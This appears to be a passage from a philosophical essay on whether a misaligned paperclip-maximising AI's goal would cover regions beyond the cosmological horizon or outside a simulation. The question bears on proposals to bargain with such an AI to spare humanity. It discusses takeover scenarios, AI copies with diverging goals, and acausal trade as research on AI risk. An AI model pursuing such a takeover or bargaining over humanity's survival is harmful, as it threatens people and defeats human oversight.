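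It doesn't help much if the far room is sometimes full. Suppose it is full or empty with equal probability at every step, whatever the agent does. A method that infers rewards from behaviour can learn only the average reward for each action, and any w is compatible with that average, as it was in the looser translation of de Blanc's table. Skalse and colleagues prove that this matters when the environment changes, for example because somebody offers to fill the room in return for the agent's cooperation. If an action's possible results have different probabilities in the new environment, data from the old one don't limit the action's average reward there.

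Developers might try to make the goals produce different behavior by including offers in training. They could tell the AI that someone far away will make a million paperclips if it gives up ten here, and lower its reward whenever it accepts. An AI that learned to refuse might have learned that distant paperclips are worthless, or that people who make such offers are lying, which would be true in training. A refusal shows only that the AI's credence in the offer, its w and the number of paperclips promised were too small in combination. Rewarding the AI for accepting would be no more informative, because it could learn to accept for the sake of the reward.

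### Emeralds and staples

The philosopher Nelson Goodman called this kind of problem the new riddle of induction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* describes a gemmologist who has examined many emeralds before some time t, all of them green. Goodman defines a thing as "grue" if somebody examines it before t and it is green, or if nobody examines it before t and it is blue. Every emerald the gemmologist has examined is therefore grue as well as green. These observations support "all emeralds are grue" exactly as well as "all emeralds are green", but the two hypotheses predict different colours for an emerald first examined after t.

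Goals can be constructed in the same way. Let a "claple" be a paperclip inside the region the AI can affect or a staple outside it. An AI that wanted claples would have the same training record as one that wanted paperclips, but it would turn down an offer of distant paperclips and accept one of distant staples. So the wide and narrow readings are only two of an unlimited number of goals that fit the record, and under some of the others, someone bargaining with the AI would have to offer something other than paperclips.

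The narrow goal is more like another of Goodman's examples, the claim that all the men in a room are third sons. Finding one man there who is a third son does not support that claim, whereas finding one piece of copper that conducts electricity does support the claim that all copper does. Rudolf Carnap, a philosopher who worked on the logic of induction, proposed ruling out words whose definitions mention a particular time or place. The definition of "grue" mentions t, and both the definition of "claple" and the narrow goal mention the AI's region. If learning followed Carnap's rule, it would favour the wide reading.

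Goodman answered that this depends on which words a person starts with. Let "bleen" mean blue if examined before t, and green otherwise. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define green as "grue if examined before t, and bleen otherwise", so for that person "green" would be the word whose definition includes a time. The two languages are symmetrical. Goodman concluded that people prefer "green" because it is better entrenched, meaning that they have used it in many more predictions.

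Entrenchment is a good reason not to worry about claples, because an AI that has learned from human writing has encountered the concept of a paperclip many times and that of a claple never. Entrenchment is a weaker reason to dismiss the narrow goal, because people often restrict their aims to their surroundings without saying so. Someone who says "there's no milk" means in the fridge, and an office manager who wants more paperclips wants them in the office. So although a paperclip in another galaxy is still a paperclip in the normal sense of the word, a goal of having more paperclips may not include it.

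The gemmologist is also better off than the AI's developers, since she can wait until t and look at an emerald. The developers can never make a similar check on a region that sends no signals. Even if the AI could see a paperclip there, it could not learn from the sight whether to value it.

### What a restriction costs

When the evidence fits two hypotheses equally well, people often prefer the simpler one. The wide goal looks simpler, because "paperclips" is shorter than "paperclips inside the region I can affect". Solomonoff induction, a mathematical theory of prediction from the 1960s, makes this preference exact. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) describes each hypothesis as a computer program that outputs a string of zeros and ones. A program ℓ bits long receives a weight of 2^−ℓ before any evidence is considered, so each extra bit halves the weight.

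We can treat goals the same way. If the restriction to nearby paperclips takes k extra bits to write, the odds of the narrow goal against the wide one are 1 to 2^k. For k = 10, they are 1 to 1,024. If these were the only two candidates, the wide goal would have a probability of 1,024/1,025, or about 99.9%. Training would not change that figure. Evidence multiplies the odds between two hypotheses by the ratio of its probabilities under each, and that ratio is 1 here because the evidence in every episode is equally probable under both goals.

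An AI is not a Solomonoff predictor, but there are reasons to expect something similar in real training. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) cites research suggesting that neural networks tend towards simple functions. The paper suggests that a network may be able to represent "follow instructions" more simply than "follow instructions in English" or "follow instructions up to a particular time step".

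An AI could also value distant paperclips partially, giving them a weight between 0 and 1. A weight of exactly 0 or 1 takes little space to write down, while an arbitrary weight specified to ten binary places takes about ten bits. A simplicity prior would therefore put more probability on an AI that ignores distant paperclips, or on one that values them fully, than on an AI with any particular weight in between.

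But the figure of 99.9% holds only if there is just one narrow goal. An AI could want paperclips on Earth, paperclips it made itself, paperclips that a camera could see or paperclips within a certain distance, and all of these exclude the far side of the horizon. Up to 1,024 restrictions can be written in ten bits. If all of them fitted the training record and excluded the place in question, each would have 1/1,024 of the wide goal's weight, and together they would equal it. The true number is surely much smaller, since most strings of ten bits would not express a sensible restriction. But the narrow reading gets the combined weight of all the restrictions that leave the region out, so it is more likely than a comparison with any single restriction suggests.

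A deeper difficulty is that the length of a description depends on the language. Neth gives the example of a string that begins with ten zeros. In an ordinary programming language, a program that prints zeros forever is shorter than one that prints ten zeros and then switches to ones, but in a language with different basic operations it can be longer. Neth calls the machine that runs such a language "gruesome", after Goodman's word. A translator program can run programs from one general-purpose language in another, so the lengths in the two languages differ by at most the length of the translator. But a translator is likely to be far longer than ten bits, so a description that is ten bits shorter in one language may not be shorter in another.

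A language that favours the narrow goal could be a natural one for an AI. Suppose the AI models the world as a list of things it might run into, each with a position relative to itself. "Every paperclip on my list" is then about as short as a rule can be, and the wide goal needs an extra clause to include paperclips that are not on the list. If that clause adds ten bits, the odds are 1,024 to 1 in favour of the narrow goal.

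That reversal is uncertain, because the same short rule can lead to either reading, depending on how the AI organises what it later learns. The AI will at some point come to believe in distant regions, since otherwise nobody could offer it anything there. If it adds their contents to the list, "every paperclip on my list" becomes the wide goal even though the rule hasn't changed. If it stores its beliefs about them separately, as a theory about the universe, the rule still leaves out distant paperclips.

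Defenders of Solomonoff's theory have a standard answer to the worry about the choice of language. In *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) argue that the choice matters only for short sequences of data, because predictions made in different languages converge as data accumulate. They add that one can make any sequence long by putting all existing scientific knowledge in front of it. This works for predicting what an observer will see next, but it does not help with w, because the wide and narrow goals lead to the same observations in training, however long training lasts. Two learners could agree about the next observation and still disagree forever about the value of a place that sends no observations. A real AI also could not follow the theory exactly, because Solomonoff's weights are not computable, and Neth argues that computable approximations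 do not always converge.

Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, calls it a basic lesson of machine learning that no learner succeeds everywhere. Every learner needs assumptions, which help it in some circumstances and mislead it in others. How an AI extends its goal will depend on the assumptions built into its architecture, training data and training algorithm. For an AI that learned mostly from human writing, these probably favour the wide reading somewhat, because textbooks and encyclopedias describe the world from no particular position. That is a reason to put the chance of a wide goal higher than the self-centred list would suggest, but nowhere near 99.9%. The ten bits were only an illustration, and the real k is the extra length in whatever internal language the network has developed.

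### Where the feedback came from

Every reward the AI ever received followed something that happened nearby, which supports the narrow reading. A mechanism for valuing distant paperclips would never have increased its reward. It is therefore hard to see how training could produce an AI that cares more about a hypothetical place it cannot perceive than about the surroundings it was trained in.

The argument is strong against an AI that cares *more* about distant places, but an AI needs only to give distant paperclips some weight above zero to make a sacrifice for them. The argument also assumes that valuing distant paperclips requires a separate mechanism. Suppose it does, and that one of the network's parameters affects only how it values the far room. Changing this parameter doesn't affect the reward, so the reward doesn't push it in either direction. Many developers use weight decay, which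 steadily shrinks parameters and would pull this one towards zero. The narrow reading would then be the likely result.

But the network may instead have a single mechanism that recognises paperclips in its model of the world and adds up their value. Training strengthens that mechanism because it works on nearby paperclips. The mechanism then applies to distant paperclips too, unless something prevents this, and training has never rewarded the AI for preventing it. So the answer depends largely on whether training would have to add concern for distant places or remove it.

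Some training pushes towards the shared mechanism. If the developers count paperclips in closed drawers, an AI that values only the paperclips it can see will get less reward than one that values them all. To do well, it has to learn a concept of paperclips that includes those out of sight. It also needs such a concept to predict what is in drawers and other people's offices. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher quoted in Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023), expects an AI's goals to be pointers to things in its world model. On that view, the goal covers whatever the concept covers. Carlsmith doubts that pointers differ clearly from direct representations, though. An AI can also open drawers, so it could have learned to value only the paperclips it could find if it looked.

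Ngo and colleagues give a broader argument for expecting an AI's goals to extend beyond its training episodes. They define broadly scoped goals as those that apply to long timeframes, large scales, wide ranges of tasks or unprecedented situations. An AI that performs well in situations unlike those in its training probably does so because it has learned robust, high-level concepts, and they expect its goals to use the same concepts. Their main example is InstructGPT, an OpenAI model that learned from human feedback to follow instructions in English. It also followed instructions in French, which suggests that it had learned some general idea of obedience. They compare this to people, who grow up seeking the approval of those around them and often go on to seek it from strangers across the world, or even from later generations.

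In the French example, the AI applied a concept beyond the episodes that taught it, but anyone could still have read and graded the French answers. The wish for approval from later generations is a closer match, since nobody will live to receive that approval. It shows that a creature that learned only from its own surroundings can come to care about something it will never observe. But people can influence what later generations think, and a reputation for caring about posterity may benefit them while they are alive. Neither is true for a region that the AI's actions never reach.

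In an endnote, Ngo and colleagues mention a further argument, which they credit to Yudkowsky, that more intelligent agents should be more rational and that a rational agent will not accept limits on the scope of its goal. For example, an agent that is nearly certain it has succeeded will keep making bigger plans to become more certain. This pursuit of certainty could well make an AI's plans enormous, but it doesn't raise w, because an agent can give distant paperclips no utility and still be a consistent expected utility maximiser. An AI that wants one paperclip on a particular desk might fill a galaxy with computers to check that the paperclip is there, without valuing paperclips anywhere else.

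Training has fewer chances to correct a goal that extends too far in space than one that extends too far in time. Carlsmith imagines an AI whose developers reward it for getting gold coins during an episode. If coins were the only gold things around, it could learn to want gold things in general. Its developers could find this out by placing it where gold cupcakes are easier to get than gold coins. It could also learn to want gold coins at any time, but Carlsmith warns against assuming that it will, because training puts direct pressure only on what happens within the episode. An AI that wants coins later may give up some now to get them, and the developers can then train it out of doing so. An AI that wants paperclips beyond the horizon has nothing to give up in an ordinary episode, though this also means that training does less to encourage its goal.

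Experiments on existing models can show which way networks tend to generalise, but they always test places where somebody can check the answer.

### A goal with no answer yet

There may be no fact about whether the AI's goal is wide or narrow, although the discussion so far has assumed that there is one and that outsiders cannot discover it. Saul Kripke, in his 1982 book on Wittgenstein, imagines someone who has never added numbers as large as 57. He defines "quus" as an operation that matches addition when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives the answer 5. Every sum the person has done fits both "plus" and "quus". Kripke's sceptic argues that no fact about the person's past makes it true that they meant "plus" rather than "quus".

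Most people feel sure that they meant "plus", and many philosophers have tried to say why. The sceptical conclusion is easier to believe about a trained AI, which may have no general rule about paperclips, only a large set of learned tendencies that agree in every situation from its training. Ngo and colleagues say that an AI may learn several goals at once, which could interact in complicated ways in new situations. Researchers with full access to such a network might find no part of it that represents the boundary of its goal, because training never required the network to represent one.

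The network would still produce some answer if somebody asked it about distant paperclips, but the answer might depend on the wording. An offer of "ten planets full of paperclips" could trigger the tendencies it learned from making paperclips, while an offer of "changes to matter you will never encounter" might trigger none. In that case w would have a different value for each description, and neither value would represent the AI's real goal better than the other.

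An AI whose training left this question open might settle it by reflection. It could ask which goal best explains its past behavior, but a goal that covers unobservable places and one that doesn't would explain it equally well, so it would need another standard. A preference for simple principles might lead it to the wider goal, while a policy of valuing only what training actually rewarded would lead it to the narrower one. Its choice between these standards would come from tendencies that training had shaped for other purposes, and could depend on which consideration it happened to think of first.

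Anyone offering the AI planets would then have to predict what it will value after reflection, as well as what it values now. Timing may also be a problem, because in Matolcsi's proposal the AI must commit to sparing humanity before it becomes much more intelligent, when it may not yet have worked out whether its goal covers those planets.

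## Does a goal learned here cover ordinary matter beyond the cosmological horizon?

Space beyond the cosmological event horizon is probably the least difficult kind of unobservable region. An AI should have no trouble recognising a paperclip there, but that paperclip might still not count toward its goal.

### How far light can still go

The space between distant galaxies is expanding. Cosmologists describe this with a scale factor a(t), the size of space at time t relative to its size today. As space stretches, a light ray that leaves Earth now covers less and less of today's map each year. Measured in today's distances, the total it will ever cover is

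R = c × ∫ dt / a(t),

where c is the speed of light and the integral runs from now to the end of time. If a(t) grows fast enough, R is finite.

In *The Edges of Our Universe*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2021) calculates R, the distance to the event horizon, for the standard model of cosmology, in which lengths eventually double every 12 billion years. If space already expanded at that rate, light would cover about 8.7 billion light years, measured in today's distances, in the first 12 billion years, half as much in the next 12 billion, and so on, for a total of 17.3 billion. R is actually 16.5 billion light years, because space is currently expanding somewhat faster than that.

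| Radius on today's map (billion light years) | What lies inside it |
|---|---|
| 8.2 | Places a probe could reach and still send a message home |
| 16.5 | Places that something leaving Earth now could reach (the event horizon) |
| 46.4 | Places whose early light has already arrived here (the observable universe) |
| 62.9 | Places whose early light will arrive here eventually |

The reachable region contains about 20 billion galaxies, less than 5% of those in the observable universe. Each year its radius shrinks by about one light year, which puts roughly three more galaxies out of reach. In about 150 billion years, only the 55 galaxies of our Local Group, which gravity holds together, will still be reachable.

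The cosmological horizon separates events rather than places. Astronomers can see many galaxies beyond it by light that left them billions of years ago, but light leaving those galaxies today will never reach us. According to *The Expanding Universe* (Davis, 2025), this is true of most galaxies in images such as the Hubble Deep Field. Ord finds that, for a galaxy about 31 billion light years away, we will never see anything that happened after the universe was 4.1 billion years old. The universe is now 13.8 billion years old, so an AI on Earth could observe that galaxy's early history but never a civilisation that arose there later. If its goal covered only what it could ever observe, it would count a paperclip made there early enough and ignore an identical one made later.

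### The same matter, as far as anyone can tell

Cosmologists generally assume that the universe looks much the same from every position and in every direction. Davis notes that observations support this when averaged over regions a few hundred million light years across. Astronomers also see no sign that the laws of nature differ between the regions they can observe, according to an essay in the magazine Nautilus. In *Concluding Perspective* (2001), the astronomer Martin Rees compares the limit of the observable universe to the horizon around a ship in mid-ocean, where there is nothing special about the water.

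Nobody can check this for the whole universe. Ellis (2006) points out in *Issues in the Philosophy of Cosmology* that some theories of the early universe predict many separate domains far beyond our view, each with different values for its physical parameters. Such a domain might contain nothing that resembles a paperclip, and an AI would then have to translate its goal as de Blanc's agent did.

The region between 16.5 and 46.4 billion light years from us makes up about 95% of the observable universe by volume, and all of it is now beyond the event horizon. The old light we receive from it suggests that it developed in the same way as our own neighbourhood. So the AI would have good evidence that a planet there is the same kind of thing as a planet here, and that steel wire there bends as it does here.

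### If the horizon does not last

The event horizon exists only if the expansion keeps accelerating. Davis says that the growth of space must approach at least an exponential rate. Ord's condition is weaker, and the math supports it, because the integral for R would be finite even if a(t) grew only as the square of time. If the acceleration stopped for good, R would have no limit, and light from any galaxy would eventually arrive.

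Whether the universe's expansion keeps accelerating depends on dark energy, the unknown cause of the acceleration. Lea's *Dark energy is still accelerating the expansion of the universe* (June 2026) reports a finding that the expansion is still speeding up. Schilling's *Dark energy could be fading* (November 2026) reports that a survey of millions of galaxies suggests the universe is not expanding as the standard model predicts, and that some data hint at a remote possibility of eventual collapse. The final results of a separate 20-year survey do not quite fit the standard model either, according to Quanta Magazine's *What Makes Up the Cosmos?* (2026). These findings are compatible, since dark energy could be weakening while the expansion still accelerates.

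An AI that cared only about places it could eventually reach could still give some value to matter beyond the horizon, because the horizon might disappear. Suppose a distant party promised it 1,000 planets' worth of paperclips, and it gave a 5% probability to the horizon disappearing in time to collect them. It would then value the promise at about 50 nearby planets' worth, before any allowance for doubt about the other party. The paperclips would have to last a very long time, though. Ord warns that if travel had no limit, most matter might have decayed before a civilisation arrived to use it.

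### A probe that never reports back

One argument that the goal does cover such matter starts from something the AI makes and can later no longer observe. Yudkowsky's *Belief in the Implied Invisible* (2008) makes a parallel argument about belief. Yudkowsky imagines sending a photon into empty space and asks whether it still exists once the expansion of the universe has carried it permanently out of reach. Well-tested laws of physics imply that it does. Believing that it vanished would require adding a special law about photons that nobody can catch. The photon is an example of what Yudkowsky calls the "implied invisible", and believing in it requires no evidence beyond the evidence for the laws.

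He then replaces the photon with a spaceship that founds a colony so far away that the colonists can never send a message back. Anyone deciding whether to launch it has to judge whether the colonists' happiness is worth the effort. Yudkowsky's *The Fabric of Real Things* (2012) uses a similar ship in an example of a true statement that nobody can test: the ship still exists after it crosses the horizon.

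An AI expanding through space would face this decision for most of the matter it could use. A probe travelling at nearly the speed of light could reach places 16.5 billion light years away, but it could report back from no farther than half that distance. A sphere of half the radius has one eighth of the volume, so the AI would never hear from seven eighths of the region it could reach. The proportion is smaller for slower probes. At half the speed of light, a probe could travel about 8.2 billion light years and report back from up to 5.5 billion, leaving about 70% of its reachable region out of contact.

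Suppose the AI can build two kinds of probe. One keeps making paperclips after it passes the reporting limit, and the other switches itself off there. An AI whose goal ended at that limit would have no preference between them, so it would choose the second if building it meant giving up one fewer paperclip. That seems odd for an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible. An AI that sent probes past the limit for any reason other than keeping rivals out would be valuing things it could never observe.

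The argument works less well for goals than for beliefs. An AI would be wrong about physics if it expected its probe to vanish, but it could expect the probe to carry on and place no value on its output without being wrong about anything. Leaving out the output might make the goal longer to describe, though that depends on how the AI represents its goal, as we saw in the discussion of simplicity.

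Even if the argument succeeds, it doesn't extend the goal as far as a payer would need. The probe falls out of contact because the distance a signal can still cover shrinks while the probe moves away. Measured in today's distances, neither the probe nor anything it builds will ever get further than 16.5 billion light years from Earth, so they could never reach a civilisation that is now 40 billion light years away. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay notes that the person launching a ship can affect the colony, although the colony can never affect that person. In the distant payer's case, neither side can affect the other.

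Civilisations that would reward the AI for sparing Earth are an intermediate case if they are between 16.5 and 33 billion light years away. Ord points out that a civilisation up to 33 billion light years away could still affect some of the places we can affect. Its ships could meet the AI's probes in between, where the probes could present evidence that the AI had spared Earth and collect a reward. The AI at home would never hear about it, but this would be an ordinary causal trade. An AI that valued what its probes did after losing contact with it would have a reason to take part, even if it placed no value on paperclips beyond its reach.

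Rees goes further in the wide direction, though he is writing about what science can sensibly discuss. Nobody doubts that galaxies exist merely because today's telescopes are too weak to show them. Other galaxies are invisible because their light has not had time to arrive, and in a decelerating universe our descendants would see them. In *Numerical coincidences and 'tuning' in cosmology* (2004), he argues that waiting billions of years to see a galaxy differs only in degree from waiting decades. From there it is a small step to galaxies that nobody here will ever see, and his earlier paper goes on to ask whether completely separate universes are any less real. An AI could extend its goal by the same steps. However, the steps show only that there is no obvious place to stop, and the AI's goal could still have an arbitrary limit.

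### Two probes in opposite directions

Every observer is at the centre of its own event horizon, so a goal worded as "paperclips inside my horizon" would cover different places as the AI moved, and different places for each of its copies.

Suppose the AI sends two copies of itself in opposite directions at nearly the speed of light, and each stops 6 billion light years away, measured on today's map. A light signal sent today can eventually reach places up to 16.5 billion light years away on that map, but one sent when the copies stop can reach only 10.5 billion. The copies are 12 billion light years apart, so neither can ever send the other a signal.

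| AI | Region inside its horizon (billion light years from Earth) | Counts the west copy's paperclips? | Counts the east copy's paperclips? |
|---|---|---|---|
| At home | 10.5 west to 10.5 east | yes | yes |
| West copy | 16.5 west to 4.5 east | yes | no |
| East copy | 4.5 west to 16.5 east | no | yes |

The three AIs run the same code but have different goals. If the west copy could somehow give up one of its own paperclips to add a million to the east copy's stock, it would refuse, even though accepting would serve the home AI's goal. The home AI would therefore have had a good reason, before launch, to give both copies a goal that did not depend on their location.

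The AI at home has a similar problem with its own future. A galaxy 12 billion light years to the east is within its horizon today but will be outside it by the time the copies arrive. If the AI judges the whole future by today's horizon, it wants its later self to keep valuing that galaxy, so it has a reason to rewrite its goal before the galaxy leaves the horizon.

A consistent version of the shrinking goal counts, at each date, whatever is inside the horizon on that date. An AI with that goal would have no reason to rewrite it, but it would behave strangely, bringing as much matter home as possible before the expansion carried it away, instead of using the matter where it found it. By Ord's generous upper estimate, it could save the contents of about 2 billion of the 20 billion galaxies it could reach.

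These examples are a problem for a boundary that moves with the AI, but the AI could instead set the boundary once and keep it. Its goal could be paperclips within 16.5 billion light years of Earth, using distances as they were on a certain day. Every copy could hold that goal wherever it went, and an AI trying to stop its goal from shrinking might well choose it. The result would be the same if the goal covered everything the AI or any of its copies could ever reach. A copy loses at least as much reach as it gains by travelling, so no number of copies can extend the total beyond the original 16.5 billion light years. Under either goal, w is zero for a payer 40 billion light years away.

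People often have aims of this kind. A mayor may want less crime in her own town and care little about crime elsewhere. If she moves away and runs for office again, her aim may shift to the new town. Someone who grew up beside a river may instead want that particular river to be clean, no matter where he lives later. Neither aim is irrational.

The event horizon might seem a natural place for a fixed boundary. *Is Many Likelier than Few?* (2001), a paper on how to reason from the fact that one exists as an observer, questions whether observers beyond the event horizon belong in a count of the observers in "our universe". It argues that, for practical purposes, they might as well live in a different one. An AI that learned from human writing to want paperclips "in the universe" would have learned an ambiguous phrase. Ord complains that many discussions confuse the limits in the table above,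 and people also use "universe" to mean everything that exists.

Training seems unlikely to set a goal's boundary at the cosmological horizon. No reward ever depended on whether a galaxy was 16 or 17 billion light years away, and an AI that seized control a year later would have a slightly smaller region within its boundary only because of the delay. If an AI's goal does have a fixed boundary, the AI more likely added it while making an already narrow goal more precise than learned it in training.

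### Caring only about what one has caused

Training could more easily tie a goal to the AI's own actions. If developers reward an AI for each paperclip it makes, "paperclips I have caused" describes what they rewarded at least as well as "paperclips" does. An AI with the first goal would care about what its probes did after it lost contact with them, because it launched them, but not about paperclips that a stranger made beyond the horizon.

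Human feelings about unobservable events often fit this pattern. If a man's daughter left on Yudkowsky's colony ship, he would keep hoping she was happy, though he might never think about strangers in equally distant galaxies. In another comment under the essay, the writer imagines programming a box that tortures someone for 50 years and then destroys all the evidence. The writer finds this terrible even though nobody outside will ever observe it, but he or she also caused it by programming the box. Neither example shows that people care about distant events they had no part in.

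Developers could test for a crude form of this goal without sending anything into space, by giving the AI ten finished paperclips and a machine that melts ten paperclips to make one. An AI that counted only its own output would use the machine, while an AI that wanted paperclips to exist would not. Rewarding the total number of paperclips at the end would remove the crude goal. A subtler form would remain, in which the AI counts the difference it makes, subtracting whatever it destroys. That AI wouldn't use the machine either, and in training it would always behave the same as an AI that wanted as many paperclips as possible everywhere.

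Whether an AI with the subtler goal would value a distant payment depends on what it means by making a difference. In the usual causal sense, the AI makes no difference to a payer beyond the horizon, so the payment counts for nothing. But if the payer would make the paperclips only for an AI that spares humanity, an AI inclined to acausal trade might think they exist because of its choice. It would then value the payment, which is all the payer needs, while remaining indifferent to distant paperclips that would have existed anyway.

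The causal version of this goal is probably the most serious alternative to the wide reading among the goals that exclude the region beyond the horizon. It can explain the probe, it fits how developers give rewards, and it doesn't require a boundary in space. A payer could not rule it out by watching how the AI used its own probes.

### An AI on the far side

Human values raise the same question. The alignment researcher Alex Turner has imagined a universe whose two halves never interact after an initial moment. In that moment, a person in the left half specifies the utility function of an AI in the right half. From then on, nothing either of them does can affect the other's half. Turner assumes, for simplicity, that each one's total utility is the sum of the utilities of the two halves:

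u(whole history) = u(left half) + u(right half).

Turner wanted to show that the danger from a power-seeking AI depends partly on its surroundings. If the AI considers only what its actions cause, the left half adds a constant to its expected utility, so it has no reason to harm the person there. Aligning it would still be difficult, and a poor specification would waste half a universe.

That waste matters only if the person values the right half at all. Turner does. He would rather start a universe that fills with flourishing people than one that fills with suffering, even though he might never see either. A reader of the thought experiment objected that an AI there is safer mainly to the extent that one cares less about its half, which the reader described as giving that half a very low coefficient. This coefficient is the human counterpart of w, and Turner and the reader evidently disagreed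 about what it should be.

The example does not show that Turner's own values are fully wide, because the person in the left half chose how the right half would begin. A harder test would use a right half that nobody in the left half had started. One could ask a person in the left half how much they would give up if an accurate predictor in the right half would help its inhabitants flourish only if it predicted that sacrifice. Many people would probably say flourishing is good wherever it happens. Fewer would give up much for it, and some who refused would doubt the predictor rather than the value of the lives.

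Suppose the AI in the thought experiment wants paperclips in both halves equally, so that w is 1, and someone in the left half promises to make a million of them if it behaves well. If the AI considers only the effects of its actions, it will still treat what happens in the left half as fixed and ignore the promise. Someone beyond the horizon who has no way to meet the AI's probes can therefore influence it with such a promise only if the AI both values paperclips there and treats its own choice as evidence about whether they will exist.

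## Does a goal learned in one world cover the world outside a simulation, or simulations elsewhere?

Matter beyond the horizon is probably the same as matter here, but an AI in a simulation can't assume the same of matter in the host world. One reader of an online story about a paranoid paperclip maximiser described how such an AI might reason. If its world is a simulation, the beings who built it have enormous computing power and don't seem to care about simulated humans, whom they have allowed to suffer a great deal. The physics outside is probably different, and iron atoms may not exist. This AI counts something as a paperclip only if at least 90% of its atoms are iron, so without iron it could never make one outside. It might as well assume that its own world is real and make paperclips there.

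An AI with that definition gives a host world without iron a weight w of zero, so offering it planets there would not influence it. But the AI has little reason to be sure that iron is missing. If it thinks there is a 30% chance that the host world has iron, and applies no other discount, it values ten planets there as much as three nearby ones. Matolcsi's simulators in particular would presumably copy the physics they know, because they want to reproduce societies like their own. If they use real planets under an artificial sky instead of computers, the AI's iron and theirs are the same element, and the host world is no harder to value than distant space.

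The definition is also ambiguous. "Iron" could mean an element built from fundamental particles. A simulated paperclip contains no such element, so an AI in a simulation would never have made a paperclip. Or "iron" could mean whatever material the paperclips around the AI are made of. Then its own paperclips are iron by definition, and the metal outside may or may not be the same material. If the host world has nothing like iron, the AI would ignore that world under either meaning. If the host world does have iron, a planet there would be what the AI wants under the first meaning but could be worthless to it under the second.

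### What a simulated AI's words refer to

Philosophers have studied this ambiguity as a question about language. In *The meaning of 'meaning'*, Hilary Putnam (1975) imagines Twin Earth, a planet nearly identical to Earth. A liquid there looks and tastes like water and quenches thirst, but has a different chemical formula, abbreviated XYZ. In 1750, when neither planet had the chemistry to tell the liquids apart, a speaker on Earth and his double on Twin Earth could have had the same thoughts when they said "water". Putnam argues that the first man was still talking about H₂O and the second about XYZ. What a word refers to depends on the speaker's surroundings as well as on what is in the speaker's head.

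Another of his examples is closer to paperclips. On Twin Earth, the pots that people call "aluminium" are made of molybdenum, and only an expert could tell the difference. If we extend the example from words to goals, an AI on Earth that wanted aluminium pots and an identical AI on Twin Earth would want different metals, even though researchers who examined the two networks would find no difference between them.

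According to Putnam, people can introduce a word like "water" by pointing. Someone points at the liquid in a glass and says it is called water. After that, "water" refers to whatever is the same liquid as most of what the speaker's community has called water, and it may take a great deal of research to find out what that liquid is.

An AI that has spent its whole existence in a simulation learned "paperclip" from things in its own world, which are patterns in the simulators' computer. On this account, its word refers to such patterns. A steel paperclip in the host world would be like XYZ to a speaker from Earth, because it looks right but is something else underneath. If the AI's goal followed the word, the AI would not value host-world steel in itself, although it might still want the simulators' planets as material for computers that could run more of the right patterns.

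The theory could still allow a goal learned in a simulation to cover the world outside. Someone who points at a glass of gin, thinking it is water, does not make "water" mean gin. Putnam says that when the speaker's assumption about the sample is false, one of a series of fallback conditions replaces the definition. An AI that had always assumed its paperclips were ordinary matter might treat the discovery that they are patterns in a computer as a mistake of this kind. It could then fall back on the nearest thing to what it had assumed, which might well be the steel in the host world.

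In a 1981 book, the same philosopher argued that a brain that has always lived in a vat, with a computer supplying its experiences, cannot truthfully say "I am a brain in a vat". Its word "vat" refers to the vats in its experienced world, and it isn't in one of those. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skepticism and Content Externalism* describes an example he used to motivate this. There are no trees on Mars, but a Martian sees a blob of paint and happens to form a mental image exactly like a human's image of a tree. The Martian has had no contact with trees, so the resemblance does not make it an image of a tree.

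In *The Matrix as Metaphysics*, David Chalmers (2003) points out that the meanings of many words do not depend on what the speaker's world contains. The meanings of "brain" and "water" may, but "friend", "philosopher" and "computer" plausibly mean the same to anyone in any world. He calls these words semantically neutral. A simulated AI needs such words to understand an offer of planets in the host world, and with them it can form the thought that somebody outside is running its world on a computer and intends to reward it.

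So the AI can understand the offer, but whether it wants the reward depends on what "paperclip" means. If the word means a thing made of this metal, it depends on the AI's world, as "water" does. If it means a thing that holds sheets of paper together, it is closer to neutral, though "paper" then raises the same problem.

A goal also needn't follow the reference of a word. A traveller from Earth who wanted a drink of water would be content with XYZ, even after learning that it wasn't water, because it quenches thirst. A paperclip maximiser might likewise accept host-world steel. The theory of reference doesn't rule this out, because it is about what speakers refer to, not what training leads an AI to pursue.

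### Real paperclips made of bits

Chalmers thinks that people who discovered they had always lived in a simulation should still believe that the tables around them are real. They would have learned that tables consist of bits, that computation underlies physics, and that beings outside space and time created the world. Quantum mechanics similarly changed what people believe about the ultimate nature of tables without showing that there are no tables. People who imagine discovering that they live in a simulation often expect to conclude instead that nothing around them is real, and an AI that drew this conclusion might lose interest in its own paperclips.

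Chalmers argues first that any computation detailed enough to simulate physics, down to the last particle, could be what underlies real physics. Second, if a computation can play that role, it does not matter what hardware runs it or why anyone built that hardware. His later book, *Reality+* (2022), defends the same view at length using structuralism, the thesis that physical theories describe patterns of cause and effect and leave open what lies behind them.

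Nautilus' *The Simulated World According to David Chalmers* concludes that human life in a simulation is still perfectly meaningful. By the same reasoning, a paperclip maximiser's simulated paperclips would be worth as much as it had thought. Sparing humans would then be a slightly larger sacrifice, since an AI in a simulation would mind giving up its simulated planet.

The view offers less support for rewarding an AI with paperclips in the host world. On Chalmers's account, what a word refers to depends on whether the speaker is inside or outside the simulation. When someone who has always lived in a simulation says "Tucson", they mean the simulated Tucson, which he writes as Tucson*, and by "hair" they mean hair*. By the same reasoning, an AI in a simulation wants paperclips*. If its simulators promised it paperclips from their own world, they would be promising something other than what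 it wants.

What an AI's goals refer to also depends on its history. Chalmers describes a person who lived in the ordinary world until yesterday, when somebody connected him to a simulation of Las Vegas. His belief that he is in Las Vegas is false, because his idea of the city comes from the world where he has spent his life. By this reasoning, an AI trained in the host world and later moved into a simulation would still want host-world paperclips. Matolcsi's AIs grow up inside the simulation, so their concepts come from there, and they must decide what to do before they have seen anything else. The simulators could also start a simulation partway through its history, with the AI and its memories ready-made. Because that AI would have no earlier world for its concepts to come from, they would refer to whatever it is connected to now, despite its memories.

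Chalmers counts a simulated object as a paperclip only if it has the right pattern of cause and effect and the simulation has the right causal connection to somebody's experience. He calls a simulation to which nobody is connected "simply a simulation". An object with the right structure could be a paperclip, but the AI's word refers to it only if the connection is also there. A goal that required the structure but not the connection would cover matching patterns everywhere, including steel objects and paperclips in any simulation, which might help the payer.

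### What an AI can infer about its simulators

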